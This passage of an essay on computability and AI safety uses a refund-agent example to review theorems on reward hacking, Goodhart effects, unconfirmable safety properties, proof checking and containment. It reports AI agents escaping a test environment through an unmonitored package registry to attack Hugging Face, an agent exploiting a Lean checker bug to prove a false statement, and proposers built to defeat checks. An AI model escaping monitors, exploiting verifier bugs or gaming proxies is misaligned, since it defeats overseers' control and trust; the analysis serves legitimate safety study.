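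A neural network stored on a real computer has finitely many possible settings, so the finite theorem technically applies to it, but this helps little. If the refund agent can either always pay $50 or mix investigating and refusing in steps of 1%, the proxy is unhackable for any x between 5.9 and 6.1, and this range shrinks as the steps get finer. The retailer would also need to know the true rewards to find the range.

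### How far the likeness to Rice's theorem goes

Both theorems require agreement across the whole of a rich class of programs or policies, and show that little beyond trivial cases meets that requirement. The results are much weaker when the class is small.

But Skalse and colleagues allow a proxy that is equivalent to the true reward, and their theorem doesn't make such a proxy uncomputable. They assume a finite set of situations and actions, so a computer can calculate any policy's value by solving linear equations, provided somebody supplies the numbers. Rice's theorem rules out an equivalent check that a computer can run, so someone who knew the true reward exactly could escape Skalse and colleagues' result but not Rice's. The proofs also have little in common. Skalse and colleagues rely on small changes in behaviour having proportional effects on value, while the proof of Rice's theorem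 relies on putting an arbitrary computation inside a program.

The errors differ in size too. With x = 5.9, the proxy's mistake in the example lost 0.05 points. Baldan and colleagues' result means that a check that always stops can fail to distinguish agents that never pay anything from agents that pay $1 million on every claim. Neither theorem is a special case of the other.

Both proofs are limited in that they supply only the existence premise. Skalse and colleagues assume nothing about the path a search takes, and they say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition also counts disagreements that hardly matter. A policy that solves climate change but leaves the dishes dirty has a high true value and a low proxy value, so it helps make a dishwashing reward hackable, but no robot will find it while learning to wash dishes. Skalse and colleagues conclude that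 reward functions learned from human feedback are almost certainly hackable and that developers should validate the resulting policies before deployment. This advice is sensible, but a developer can't use the theorem to predict how often validation will find a problem.

### Theorems that include the search

A definition of hackability can include the search itself. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives such a definition, from Laidlaw and colleagues, which starts from a reference policy, such as the agent the retailer already uses. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under that policy, and it is hackable only if the policy with the highest proxy value has a lower true value than the reference policy.

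Suppose the current refund agent takes each of the three actions on a third of claims, for a true value of about 5.3. The proxy that counts investigations correlates with the true reward at about 0.8, and its best policy is to investigate every claim, which has a true value of 10. This proxy is therefore hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition but not under Laidlaw and colleagues'. Now suppose there is a fourth action, opening an investigation and abandoning it, with a proxy reward of 12 and a true reward of −5. The current agent never does this, so the correlation in its records is still about 0.8. But the best policy for the proxy is now to open and abandon an investigation for every claim, so the proxy is hackable under both definitions.

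*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) offers a geometric explanation of why a search would fail in the way the definition describes. The achievable frequencies of actions form a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. A search that always increases the proxy as fast as possible soon reaches the boundary of this solid. It then has to move along the boundary, turning further and further away from the direction in which the proxy increases fastest.

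We can draw a simple case on a map where the proxy increases due east and the true reward increases towards a point 30° north of east. The boundary forces the search to take these three steps:

| Step | Proxy value so far | True value so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 east | 1 | 0.87 |
| 1 east, 1 south | 2 | 1.23 |
| 1 east, 3 south | 3 | 0.60 |

Each step gains the same amount on the proxy. The third step also goes so far south that it loses true value, but the search takes it anyway because the proxy doesn't depend on movement north or south.

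To estimate how often this happens, Karwowski and colleagues generated small artificial environments, including grids and random networks of up to 512 states. They randomly chose true rewards and proxies at varying distances from them, then increased the optimisation pressure step by step. The true value rose and then fell in 19.3% of their 30,400 cases. That figure depends on the environments and proxies they sampled, so it isn't an estimate for deployed systems. About four in five cases had no such drop, which shows that the search premise can fail for an imperfect proxy.

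In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove the search premise under strong assumptions. Their agent knows its environment and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward, which depends only on outcomes. In their simplest model, each possible outcome is safe or unsafe independently of the others. Only some outcomes are attainable in each environment, and the designer must choose the proxy before knowing which ones.

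Suppose one outcome in 1,000 is safe, and an agent can attain any given outcome in only one environment in a million. If the proxy carries no information about safety, the best-scoring attainable outcome is safe with probability 1/1,000. An agent that acts at random may do much better, because most of what it does has no effect. To make the capable agent safe with probability v when a fraction u of outcomes are safe, the proxy must carry at least

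(1/p) × [v log₂(v/u) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − u))] bits,

where p is the probability that an outcome is attainable. For v = 0.9, u = 0.001 and p = one in a million, this comes to about 8.5 million bits. The designer in effect needs 8.5 bits for each of a million groups of outcomes, because any of the groups might turn out to be the attainable one.

Marklund and colleagues conclude that the information needed would be prohibitive for a capable agent in a complex world. For a coding agent, they suggest terabytes per outcome and millions or billions of outcomes. But 8.5 million bits is only about a megabyte, so the conclusion depends heavily on the figures assumed.

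The theorem also assumes that knowing about one outcome gives no information about any other. A person who learns that paying $5,000 for a blue teapot is bad can guess the same about a green one. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to clusters of outcomes that share a reward, and argue that a cluster may be as hard to attain as any of its members. This seems wrong for a broad cluster such as "the customer receives the correct refund", because a capable agent can nearly always attain some member of it. With p close to 1, the bound in the example falls to about 8.5 bits. The theorem shows clearly how competence makes a bad proxy dangerous, but it doesn't establish that ordinary objectives need an impossible amount of detail.

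### Searching for one improvement

A retailer that wants a better refund agent may only need to find one good candidate, rather than judge every candidate correctly. Moser and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2 that no procedure can always find one either.

In their setting, a proposer is a program that lists possible replacements for the current agent p. A searcher reads p and the proposer's code, always stops, and returns either a candidate from the list or "none found". Any candidate it returns must improve on p, and it must return one whenever the list contains an improvement. As before, a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. Here, p scores 0.

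The proof builds a proposer that lists a candidate q first and then repeats p forever. The program q runs the searcher on this list and outputs 0 if the searcher picks q, and 1 if it doesn't. If the searcher picks q, q scores 0 and is not an improvement on p. If the searcher doesn't pick q, q scores 1, so the list does contain an improvement. The searcher has then either returned nothing, which breaks its second promise, or returned p, which is not an improvement on itself. Kleene's recursion theorem allows the proposer and q to refer to the proposer's code.

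Giving the searcher that code therefore doesn't help. Like Rice's theorem, this theorem supplies the existence premise. But somebody has to construct the proposer to defeat this particular searcher, and the theorem gives no reason to expect ordinary training to produce one.

The obstacle disappears if the searcher can set limits. Theorem 3 covers a score that counts an answer only if it arrives within T steps. The searcher examines at most B candidates and gives the proposer a fixed number of steps to produce each. It runs each candidate for T steps and returns the first that beats p, so it is always right about the bounded score.

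The candidate q is no longer a problem because it would have to run the searcher, which spends more than T steps testing candidates. So q misses the deadline and scores 0. The limits can depend on p and the proposer, as long as the searcher can calculate them before it starts.

### A chain of approved updates

Theorem 3's guarantee covers the bounded score, not the true score. Moser and colleagues' Proposition 2 shows that the two can move in opposite directions at every update. Suppose the retailer tests refund agents on six claims. The bounded score counts only correct answers that arrive within a minute, while the true score also counts slower ones.

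| Agent | Correct within a minute | Correct but slower | Wrong | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Update 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Update 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Update 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each update speeds up one slow answer and makes another wrong. A gate that is always right about the bounded score accepts all three updates, and the final agent answers half the claims wrongly. In general, with 2k claims and k updates, the bounded score rises from zero to k while the true score falls from 2k to k. No agent in the chain inspects the gate or tries to fool it. Because the two scores are equal at the end, a retailer who compared them only on the final agent would see no difference.

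The proposition proves that such a chain exists, but not that a search will follow it. Suppose the proposer also offers an agent that answers all six claims correctly within a minute. A gate that picks the agent with the highest bounded score will choose this one immediately, and the true score will stay at 6. In this example, more selection on the proxy would have helped. The harm comes from a proposer that offers a bad trade each time and a gate that accepts any gain in the bounded score.

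Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally testing with a longer time limit. If the retailer waited long enough for the slow answers, the original agent would score 6 and Update 1 would score 5, so the loss would be visible. They leave open how quickly the true score could fall if the proposer learned the schedule of these longer tests.

### Can a specification capture harm completely?

The proofs so far concern disagreements between a check or proxy and a true score that somebody has defined. *What is Harm?* (Young, 2025) addresses the earlier step from objective to specification, and argues that no specification can completely capture harm when something outside the specification determines what counts as harm.

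The argument uses information theory. Let O record whether each case is truly harmful, and let I be the information in the specification. The entropy H(O) is the average number of bits needed to state whether a case is harmful, and the mutual information I(O;I) is the number of those bits that the specification supplies. Young's theorem is that I(O;I) < H(O). He argues in a proof sketch that O is external to the specification and so must contain information that the specification lacks.

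That step assumes the conclusion. Something that originates outside a specification can still be fully described inside it. For example, a regulator's list of banned products is external to a retailer's list, but the retailer can copy it. If half the products are banned, H(O) is 1 bit per product, and the copy supplies that whole bit.

Young also proposes I(O;I)/H(O) as a measure of how well aligned a system is, where higher is better. This doesn't work, because mutual information doesn't distinguish agreement from systematic disagreement. A specification that permits exactly the banned products and bans the rest also has a ratio of 1, since anyone who knew it was reversed could recover the regulator's list from it.

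Young's medical triage example is a better argument. An AI system has to choose between treating one severely injured patient and treating five moderately injured ones. People disagree about which choice does less harm, so no single specification can match everyone's judgement. This seems right, and more data about injuries wouldn't settle the disagreement. But the argument is about conflicting objectives, and it gives no reason to think that a search will exploit the gap between the specification and people's judgements. Young labels his further claims about what agents can learn or trust as conjectures.

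### Can anyone locate the turning point beforehand?

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that training never satisfies its objective perfectly and that no written objective fully captures what developers want. Following El-Mhamdi and Hoang, they say that the effect of strong optimisation depends on how often the gap between score and goal is very large, compared with how often the goal itself takes very large values. Nobody can know this beforehand, because nobody can write the goal down mathematically, so developers can't tell at what point further optimisation becomes harmful. Maier and colleagues consider the harmful case a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI and call for a limit on optimisation.

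We don't know how often large discrepancies occur, and this uncertainty doesn't show that they are common. Maier and colleagues argue that we should expect them because a complex goal has many aspects that a proxy leaves out, and the discrepancy can grow along any of these. I expect this is true of some systems, but the argument is informal, and they acknowledge that the theorems behind it cover only particular families of distributions.

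A more serious objection is that a developer needs only a safe place to stop, which may be well short of the turning point. Karwowski and colleagues prove that a suitable early stopping rule avoids any fall in true value if the developer can bound the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Suppose the retailer knows only that the true reward increases in some direction on the map within 30° of east. A step within 60° of east then can't reduce the true value, because it is within 90° of the true direction. The first two steps are within that limit. The third is about 72° south of east, so the retailer stops before taking it, at a true value of 1.23, the highest on the path.

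If the true reward had in fact increased 30° south of east, the third step would have added about 2.37, and the retailer would have given up that gain for safety. The rule also depends on knowing the 30° bound, and Maier and colleagues could reply that developers lack exactly this knowledge.

A different approach limits selection without measuring the discrepancy. Skalse and colleagues list quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, among the alternatives to maximising a reward. A quantilizer picks at random from, say, the top 10% of candidates instead of taking the best. Each candidate is then at most ten times as likely to be chosen as in a random draw from the whole pool, so the expected harm is at most ten times as high. If one of 10,000 refund agents is a blue-teapot agent, the chance of choosing it is at most 1 in 1,000, however highly it scores. The method requires a pool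 that is mostly safe, but a proposer that has learned to produce bad candidates could fill the pool with them.

Marklund and colleagues also prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law. If some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others, even a proxy with very little information about the true reward can beat them, provided the optimisation is weak enough. The theorem shows that a useful level of optimisation exists but not how to find it.

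Maier and colleagues suggest stopping early with a safety margin. This makes sense only if developers have some evidence about the discrepancy, such as human audits during training, because otherwise they couldn't tell whether any margin was large enough. The dispute is then about how good that evidence is, and a proof that the exact turning point is unknowable doesn't settle it.

### Can computability supply both premises?

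A bolder argument would derive Goodhart's law from computability alone. An AI agent has limited resources and can represent only some of the situations it might face. The world contains computers and other agents, so an action can set off any computation. On this argument, no procedure can list all the situations that matter, and any computable proxy must be wrong in some of the unlisted ones. Optimisation then pushes the agent into these situations because the proxy does not penalise them.

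The claim about listing is doubtful as it stands. If each situation has a finite description, a simple program can list them all, as the search for violations of the $100 rule lists every possible claim. But no procedure can list all the programs with certain behavioural properties, such as the agents that never exceed $100. The difficulty is in judging situations and programs correctly, which Rice's theorem already covers.

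The larger problem is that the last step assumes the search premise. A search moves towards a region with no penalties only if the agent can score higher there than elsewhere. The retailer could give unfamiliar situations a low score by default, and optimisation would then push the agent away from them. This would sometimes penalise good behaviour, so the proxy would still be imperfect, but its errors would make the agent too cautious. Even an agent that does enter the region may do so on only one claim in a trillion.

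Completing the argument requires showing that policies with high proxy scores and bad outcomes are common, or easy for the search to find. The theorems that come closest, about rare large discrepancies or attainable outcomes, rely on assumptions about probabilities. Computability theory does show that one kind of search can find an error directly, because a proposer that can call the check and aims to get past it can write the self-referential program that the check gets wrong. In that case, the premise that the search will find an error depends on the proposer's aim and its access to the check, and a retailer may be able to influence both.

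## What finite evidence can confirm

Rice's theorem concerns checks that return a verdict on every program. The retailer could instead let the check run forever on some refund agents, as long as every verdict it gives is right. Such a check never wrongly accepts an agent, so a search has no wrong acceptances to exploit. The retailer then needs to know how many compliant agents the check can accept.

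Pérez-Acle describes these checks in terms of certificates, which are finite pieces of evidence that a fixed procedure can examine, always reaching an answer. A certificate that an agent breaks the $100 rule could be two numbers, such as claim 40 and step 7,000. To examine it, the checker runs the agent on claim 40 for 7,000 steps and adds up the payments. If every program in a set has a certificate and no other program does, the set is confirmable, because a checker can try all possible certificates in turn. Conversely, every program in a confirmable set has a certificate, because the number of steps the confirming procedure takes to output yes can serve as one.

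### Watching the Goldbach agent

The refund agent searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture and pays $200 if it finds one. If the conjecture is false, the agent eventually overpays, and anyone who watches for long enough can confirm the violation. If the conjecture is true, the agent never pays anything, but an observer can't confirm this by watching, because an agent about to overpay would have behaved the same way up to that point. Computers have found no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, and MathWorld lists the conjecture as open.

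A proof of the conjecture would certify that this one agent complies, and somebody may find such a proof. But no system of certificates can cover every compliant agent. The agent R(M, w) from the proof of Rice's theorem complies exactly when M never halts on w, so certificates for all compliant agents would let us confirm every case of non-halting, which no procedure can do.

Not every open problem produces an agent like this. The Collatz conjecture does not work as well as Goldbach's, although Pérez-Acle says it does. According to the conjecture, if you start from any positive whole number and keep halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n with 3n + 1, you always reach 1. A starting number could fail by entering a different cycle, which an agent could detect, or by producing larger and larger numbers forever. No finite stretch of calculation reveals the second kind of failure.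 The agent might therefore never pay, and so keep the $100 rule, even if the conjecture were false.

### The Rice-Shapiro theorem

The Rice-Shapiro theorem identifies the behavioural properties that a procedure can confirm. If a property is confirmable, then for every program that has it, some finite part of the program's behaviour guarantees the property, whatever the program does elsewhere.

In symbols, let C be a set of partial computable functions. Write θ ⊆ f if f gives the same output as θ on every input where θ gives one, and call θ finite if it gives outputs on only finitely many inputs. If the programs that compute functions in C form a confirmable set, then for every partial computable function f:

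f ∈ C if and only if θ ∈ C for some finite θ ⊆ f.

Let f(c) be the total that an agent has paid on claim c when it finishes that claim. The property "f(c) is never more than $100" holds for the function that gives no outputs, which is finite and part of every other function. If the property were confirmable, every function would therefore have it, including one that pays $5,000 on every claim. "Finishes every claim" also fails the test, because no finite θ finishes every claim. "Pays more than $100 on some claim" passes, because a single overpayment is enough to confirm it.

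Hoyrup (2015) states in *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions* that the properties a procedure can confirm from a program's code are exactly those it can confirm by requesting outputs from a black box. The theorem concerns sets that contain every program with a given behaviour. People can still learn a great deal from code. For example, a retailer can see that an agent with no payment instruction will never overpay. But a check that accepts all agents with no payment instruction leaves out agents that contain one and never reach it, so whether it accepts a program depends on how the program is written as well as what it does. Reading code can therefore confirm that many agents comply, but it cannot confirm this for every compliant agent.

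The equivalence between reading a program's code and watching its outputs does not hold for programs known to finish on every input. In 1958, Richard Friedberg constructed a property of such programs that a procedure can confirm from the code but not by watching. Hoyrup studies restricted languages in which every program finishes, and shows that the code adds only an upper bound on the program's position in a list of all programs in the language, which is in effect a bound on its size. Given this bound, a checker can start with the finitely many programs up to that position and rule out those whose outputs differ from what it observes. It can accept once the code-based procedure has confirmed every remaining program.

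Guaranteed termination doesn't make the $100 rule checkable. We can number the possible claims and write an agent that, on claim n, runs M on w for n steps, then pays $200 if M has halted and nothing otherwise. This agent finishes every claim, but it obeys the rule exactly when M never halts on w. Pérez-Acle uses the same construction to show that guaranteed termination isn't enough, so a restricted language has to rule out more than endless loops to make the rule checkable.

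### Safety, confidentiality and response

Pérez-Acle's Theorem 1 compares three requirements, which for the refund agent could be:

- Safety: the agent never pays more than $100 on one claim.
- Confidentiality: the agent's public log is the same whether or not the customer is on a secret fraud list.
- Response: every claim eventually gets an answer.

The theorem says which sides of each requirement a procedure can confirm. The last row of the table covers versions with a time limit.

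| Requirement | Violations confirmable? | Compliance confirmable? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Yes | No |
| Confidentiality | No | No |
| Response | No | No |
| Any of these, judged on the first T steps | Yes | Yes, as are violations, at a cost of about T steps |

Finite evidence can't confirm every violation of response, the requirement that every claim eventually gets an answer, because a customer still waiting may get one later. An agent that answers claims only after M halts violates the requirement exactly when M never halts, so confirming all violations would confirm all cases of non-halting, which is impossible. Finite evidence can't confirm all cases of compliance either. A second agent runs M for n steps on claim n, then hangs if M has halted and answers otherwise. It answers every claim exactly when M never halts, so confirming all cases of compliance would also confirm all cases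 of non-halting.

Some leaks are easy to confirm. If the first log entry is "approved" for a listed customer and "refused" for an unlisted one, no later entries can remove the difference. But a leak can also consist of a missing entry. Suppose the agent logs "received" immediately for unlisted customers, but only after M halts for listed ones. If M never halts, the empty log reveals that the customer is listed, but an observer can't tell whether the entry is missing or only late. Compliance can be hard to confirm too, since an agent that publishes the secret once M halts is confidential exactly when M never halts.

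These results assume that the observer has no clock. If the retailer requires an answer within 24 hours, an observer with a clock can confirm a breach once 24 hours pass without one. An observer who can time the log will also treat a long delay for listed customers as a leak, whatever the log contains. Most real requirements of this kind have deadlines, so the row for response overstates how hard it is to catch an unresponsive agent.

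### What a finite record can settle

Theorem 2 extends Rice-Shapiro from final outputs to everything an agent visibly does along the way, such as making payments and sending messages. A finite record β lists the opening events of a program's run on each of finitely many inputs. A program extends β if its visible events on those inputs begin as the record says. For a behavioural requirement, let C be the set of programs that meet it. Pérez-Acle proves that C is confirmable if and only if some procedure can list a set B of finite records such that

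C = {p : p extends some β in B}.

Safety fails this test because, for any record a compliant agent produces, some other agent produces the same record and overpays later. Response fails it because a finite record covers only finitely many claims.

Pérez-Acle concludes from the theorem that a requirement meant to be confirmed by evidence should describe something the program visibly does, such as publishing a signed attestation before acting. This design rule has limited use because a confirmable requirement can't forbid anything that happens after the record that confirms it. An agent that publishes its attestation and then pays out $1 million still meets the requirement. If the attestation has to precede the payment on every possible claim, the requirement covers infinitely many inputs, so no finite record can confirm it. Confirmable requirements therefore work much better for demonstrating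 an ability, such as answering a particular test claim correctly, than for limiting what an agent may do.

### The compliant agent that a rulebook omits

Suppose the retailer has a sound rulebook for compliance, meaning a procedure for checking certificates that never accepts one for an agent that breaks the $100 rule. Pérez-Acle constructs a compliant agent q that this rulebook can't certify. On any claim, q searches for a certificate of its own compliance that the rulebook accepts, and pays $200 if it finds one. Kleene's recursion theorem lets q refer to its own code. If such a certificate existed, q would find it and overpay, so the rulebook would have certified a violator. Because the rulebook is sound, no such certificate exists, so q never pays and therefore complies.

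Since q consists of the rulebook's procedure and some fixed extra code, a rulebook of n bits omits a compliant program of n bits plus a constant. In Pérez-Acle's implementations, the extra code was just under 1,000 characters.

Leaving out q does the retailer no harm, because q never answers a claim. But the rulebook, like checks that always stop, also leaves out a version of the retailer's best agent. On claim n, this version searches for its own certificate for only n steps, so the search never keeps it from answering.

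Anyone who trusts the rulebook can follow this reasoning, conclude that q complies, and add q to the list of certified programs. The enlarged rulebook then omits another compliant program. Adding finitely many programs can never complete the list, because compliance would then be confirmable, which it is not.

Pérez-Acle proves the same for confidentiality and response, though the case of compliance with response needs a small repair. There, q is supposed to answer if its search finds no certificate, but an unlimited search that finds none never finishes, so q would never answer. Limiting the search on claim n to the first n certificates solves this.

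### Safety is Π₁ and provability is Σ₁

Logicians classify statements by the quantifiers they need in front of something a computer can test. A Σ₁ statement has the form ∃w R(a, w), which says that some w passes a decidable test R for a given a. A Π₁ statement has the form ∀w R(a, w), which says that every w passes. For a refund agent p:

- "p breaks the rule" is Σ₁: ∃c ∃t Paid(p, c, t) > 100.
- "p keeps the rule" is Π₁: ∀c ∀t Paid(p, c, t) ≤ 100.

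One example, called a witness, proves a Σ₁ statement, and one counterexample refutes a Π₁ statement. The response requirement is that for every claim there is a time by which the agent has answered. This form, "for every" followed by "there is", is called Π₂. Pérez-Acle proves that confidentiality is also Π₂ and that neither requirement has a simpler equivalent, so finite evidence can neither confirm nor refute either one.

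"This statement has a proof" is Σ₁, because the proof is a witness that a computer can check. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) uses the contrast with Π₁ statements to compare two events. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In October, OpenAI published more than 700 mathematical manuscripts by an AI model, many with proofs written for Lean. In both cases, a model proposed candidates and a mechanical test kept the ones that worked. The mathematicians wanted a witness, while the people responsible for the test environment wanted the Π₁ statement that no escape was possible. Their evidence was a set of passed tests, and the agents then chained together vulnerabilities that no test had covered.

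A stronger attacker would not turn such tests into a proof. Suppose a red team's AI model proposes possible violations in any computable order and stops after a number of attempts that it can calculate in advance. Kang and Kim prove that it stops without finding a violation in infinitely many programs that do violate the rule. If there were only finitely many such programs, we could store them in a table and classify every program correctly, which is impossible. This holds whether the model guesses at random or has learned from every exploit ever written.

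We can infer little from the proof about how often "no violation found" is wrong. Even if the proof is correct, a good red team may find nearly every violation that a real coding assistant would produce. Kang and Kim call a statement "assured" only if somebody has a proof of it, and they don't allow for degrees of assurance. By that standard, an agent that has passed a million tests is no more assured on the next claim than one that has passed none. They can define the word this way, but a retailer choosing between the two agents should still prefer the one that passed the tests.

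### What Gödel's theorems add

Proof search is the most powerful general way to confirm compliance. Given a formal theory T, such as a standard set of axioms for arithmetic, a checker can generate every proof in T, one after another, and accept an agent when it finds a proof that the agent follows the $100 rule.

Kang and Kim explain why such a proof is reliable as long as T is consistent. Suppose T proved that an agent never overpays, but the agent overpaid on claim 40 at step 7,000. Writing out the calculation would give a proof in T of the overpayment, so T would be inconsistent.

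By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, some true Π₁ statements have no proof in T. The refund agents illustrate why. If T could prove compliance for every compliant agent, proof search would confirm all of them, but we know that no procedure can. Proof search therefore confirms only the agents whose compliance T can prove, and it runs forever on violators and on the remaining compliant agents.

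Gödel's second incompleteness theorem gives an example. An agent could search for a proof of a contradiction in T and pay $200 if it finds one. This agent keeps the rule exactly when T is consistent, and no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. A stronger theory can prove that this agent complies, but the same construction gives another agent whose compliance the stronger theory cannot prove. Kang and Kim still see a benefit in using proofs in T, because the retailer then relies only on the consistency of T instead of a new unproved statement for each new agent. Mathematicians have studied the consistency of T for a century.

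None of this suggests that ordinary refund agents are unprovable. Even very hard Π₁ statements can turn out to have proofs. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, is equivalent to the statement that a certain program never halts, so a refund agent could search for a counterexample to it just as the Goldbach agent does. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for anyone to read. The organisation that develops Lean ran the checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof the next day. Checking this certificate was routine compared with finding it, which took 167 years.

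People still had to establish what the checker had accepted. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that they confirmed the formal statement matched the original hypothesis, looked for extra assumptions, and ran several independent checkers. Those precautions are necessary. Kang and Kim note that two Lean releases in 2026 fixed bugs in its core checker, including one that an OpenAI agent had used to prove a false statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) advises readers to test AI-generated Lean code before trusting it, and adds that in many cases, including OpenAI's October release, nobody has yet done so systematically.

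### Admitting some programs and not others

A gatekeeper may not need to recognise every compliant program. In Pérez-Acle's Theorem 4, P is the set of compliant programs and O is the part of P that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit. The gatekeeper needs a set A, called a separator, that contains everything it must admit and nothing it must refuse:

O ⊆ A ⊆ P.

A gatekeeper that always reaches a decision exists exactly when some decidable set A satisfies this condition, and one that may keep programs waiting exists exactly when some confirmable A does. In both cases, the programs that a successful gatekeeper admits form such a set, and conversely, a procedure for A can act as the gatekeeper.

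Whether a separator exists then depends on O. If the only agents the retailer must admit are those that use its standard payment routine in a fixed way, it can recognise them from their text. But if it must admit every compliant agent marked "urgent", and may refuse all others, it would have to confirm compliance for all agents, because anyone can mark any agent urgent. Pérez-Acle proves that no separator exists in a case like this, even though the gatekeeper may refuse infinitely many compliant programs. Letting the gatekeeper make random choices doesn't help if it must never admit a violator.

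The $100 rule has a very broad separator. A template can wrap any agent and send all its payments through the standard routine, which blocks anything over the limit. A checker can recognise the template from the text, and every program written in it keeps the rule. An agent that already kept the rule behaves exactly as it did before, so the separator contains some version of every compliant behaviour. The coding assistant gives up only the freedom to write the agent in other ways. A similar template works for confidentiality if it replaces the secret with a fixed value, since an agent whose log never depended on the secret will publish the same log.

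Response is different, because any sound list for it omits some behaviours entirely, and no template can avoid this. Suppose a procedure lists agents p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, all of which answer every claim. We can then write an agent that, on claim n, runs pₙ on that claim and gives a different answer. This agent also answers every claim, but it behaves differently from every agent on the list. A retailer could reasonably accept losing those behaviours, for example by sending a claim to a member of staff if the agent hasn't answered within a day.

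Theorem 4 describes a good answer to the impossibility for prohibitions like the $100 rule. No violator is in A, so a search confined to A can't select one, however much selection pressure the retailer applies. Someone still has to prove that every program in A complies, but this is one Π₁ statement, so a single proof covers the whole set. The proof also has to match the deployed system. Kang and Kim point out that a monitor works only if every route to the forbidden action passes through it, and in July the agents left through a package registry that the monitor didn't cover.

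The template works because overpaying is an action that a short routine can recognise and block. No short routine can do the same for misleading customers, so it is much harder to find a checkable set of agents that all obey a rule against it and include a useful one. Any fault in the specification also carries over to the separator. The agent that splits a $900 claim into nine fits the template, and a retailer that ranks the admitted agents by customer satisfaction may still choose it.

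## Proofs about programs built to be checked

The payment template is one answer to the broader objection that nobody needs to verify every program. The retailer needs to verify only one refund agent, and it can tell the coding assistant to write that agent so that it is easy to verify. People raised this objection publicly in 2021, after a paper applying the halting problem to superintelligent AI got a lot of press coverage.

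### Does the halting problem rule out containment?

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) considers a hypothetical machine, far more intelligent than any person, that runs a program R on an input D describing the state of the world. A containment procedure must block the run if it would harm humans and allow it otherwise. The procedure therefore needs a function Harm(R, D) that always returns the right answer.

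Their proof that no such function exists uses the same construction as the refund agent that runs M on w first, but with an action that harms humans in place of the $200 payment. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), a survey that is itself pessimistic about containing powerful AI, points out that the proof covers only procedures that must handle arbitrary programs. To extend the proof from arbitrary programs to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that R can simulate any computation, that D can contain any input for such a simulation, and that R's language includes an operation that harms humans. They conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem and that people will have to accept some errors. They dismiss formal verification because it works only for restricted programs and inputs, whereas a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty needs an unrestricted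 language and the whole world as its input.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge disagreed in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), pointing out that Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers study particular ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet we have a proof of Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, anyone can predict the behaviour of a program that only prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. CSER added that developers could design an AI not to run arbitrary subroutines, but accepted that complex programs may still be very hard to predict in practice.

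CSER is right about the theorem, but safety proofs for some programs don't show whether a useful general AI could have one.

Fox raises a different objection, to the way Alfonseca and colleagues also use Rice's theorem to claim that it is undecidable whether a machine is superintelligent. They state the theorem for any nontrivial property, without requiring the property to be behavioural. Fox argues that traits such as being intelligent or contained may depend on how a machine works, so Rice's theorem can't settle them in general. This objection weakens the claim about recognising superintelligence more than the proof about harm, which uses the halting problem directly.

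### An AI that can run any program

Alfonseca and colleagues' assumption suggests a counter-reply to CSER, that a general AI is a particular program but can run any other program as a subroutine. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) makes the related claim that any formal system expressive enough for general AI will behave undecidably.

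The counter-reply is partly right. Suppose a refund agent runs any program that a customer attaches to a claim and pays $200 if the program halts. Even for this one fixed agent, no procedure can decide for every claim whether the agent will overpay.

But the retailer wants to know whether the agent ever overpays, and that is easy to determine. If the attached program stops immediately, the agent pays $200. This breaks the rule, so the retailer should reject the agent. The undecidable problem arises only if the retailer wants to keep this agent and block exactly the claims that would make it overpay.

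The counter-reply also needs a link between the computation and the harmful action. Suppose the agent runs every attached program but sends all its payments through the standard routine with its running total. It can then run any program and will still never pay more than $100 on a claim. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine can simulate anything and can do harm, but neither assumption rules out a guard between the simulation and the harmful action. Such a guard is also a better answer than CSER's suggestion about subroutines. Coding agents now write and run new programs all the time, so a ban on arbitrary subroutines would rule out much of what people use them for.

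McCann (2026), in *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance*, describes a design like this from the software company Mashin, with computer-checked proofs. Programs can request actions, such as calling a website, but can't carry them out. A wrapper puts every request through four checks, and if any check fails, the program loops forever and the action never happens. In Theorem 5.4, McCann states that every program for a register machine, a simple model that can express any computation, is safe inside the wrapper, however many steps it runs.

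"Safe" has a weak meaning in this theorem. McCann's formal definition permits every action after the first check, whatever the result of that check. A system that ran one check, failed it and then paid out $1 million would count as safe. The wrapper is stricter, because its code puts checks before every action. The design therefore answers the counter-reply, but the theorem proves less than its name, "governed Turing completeness", suggests. Somebody also has to choose the right checks, and a refund agent that loops forever after one refusal won't answer any more claims.

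### Types, ranges and proofs

Several established methods check a program's text and accept only programs that follow a given rule. Each method also rejects some programs that do follow it.

A type system gives every expression in a program a label, and rejects the program if the labels don't fit together. Suppose the payment instruction accepts only amounts labelled "capped", and the language allows only one payment per claim. These rules assign the label:

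- A fixed number is capped if it is at most 100.
- The smaller of 100 and any other amount is capped.
- If x and y are both capped, an expression that chooses between them is capped.

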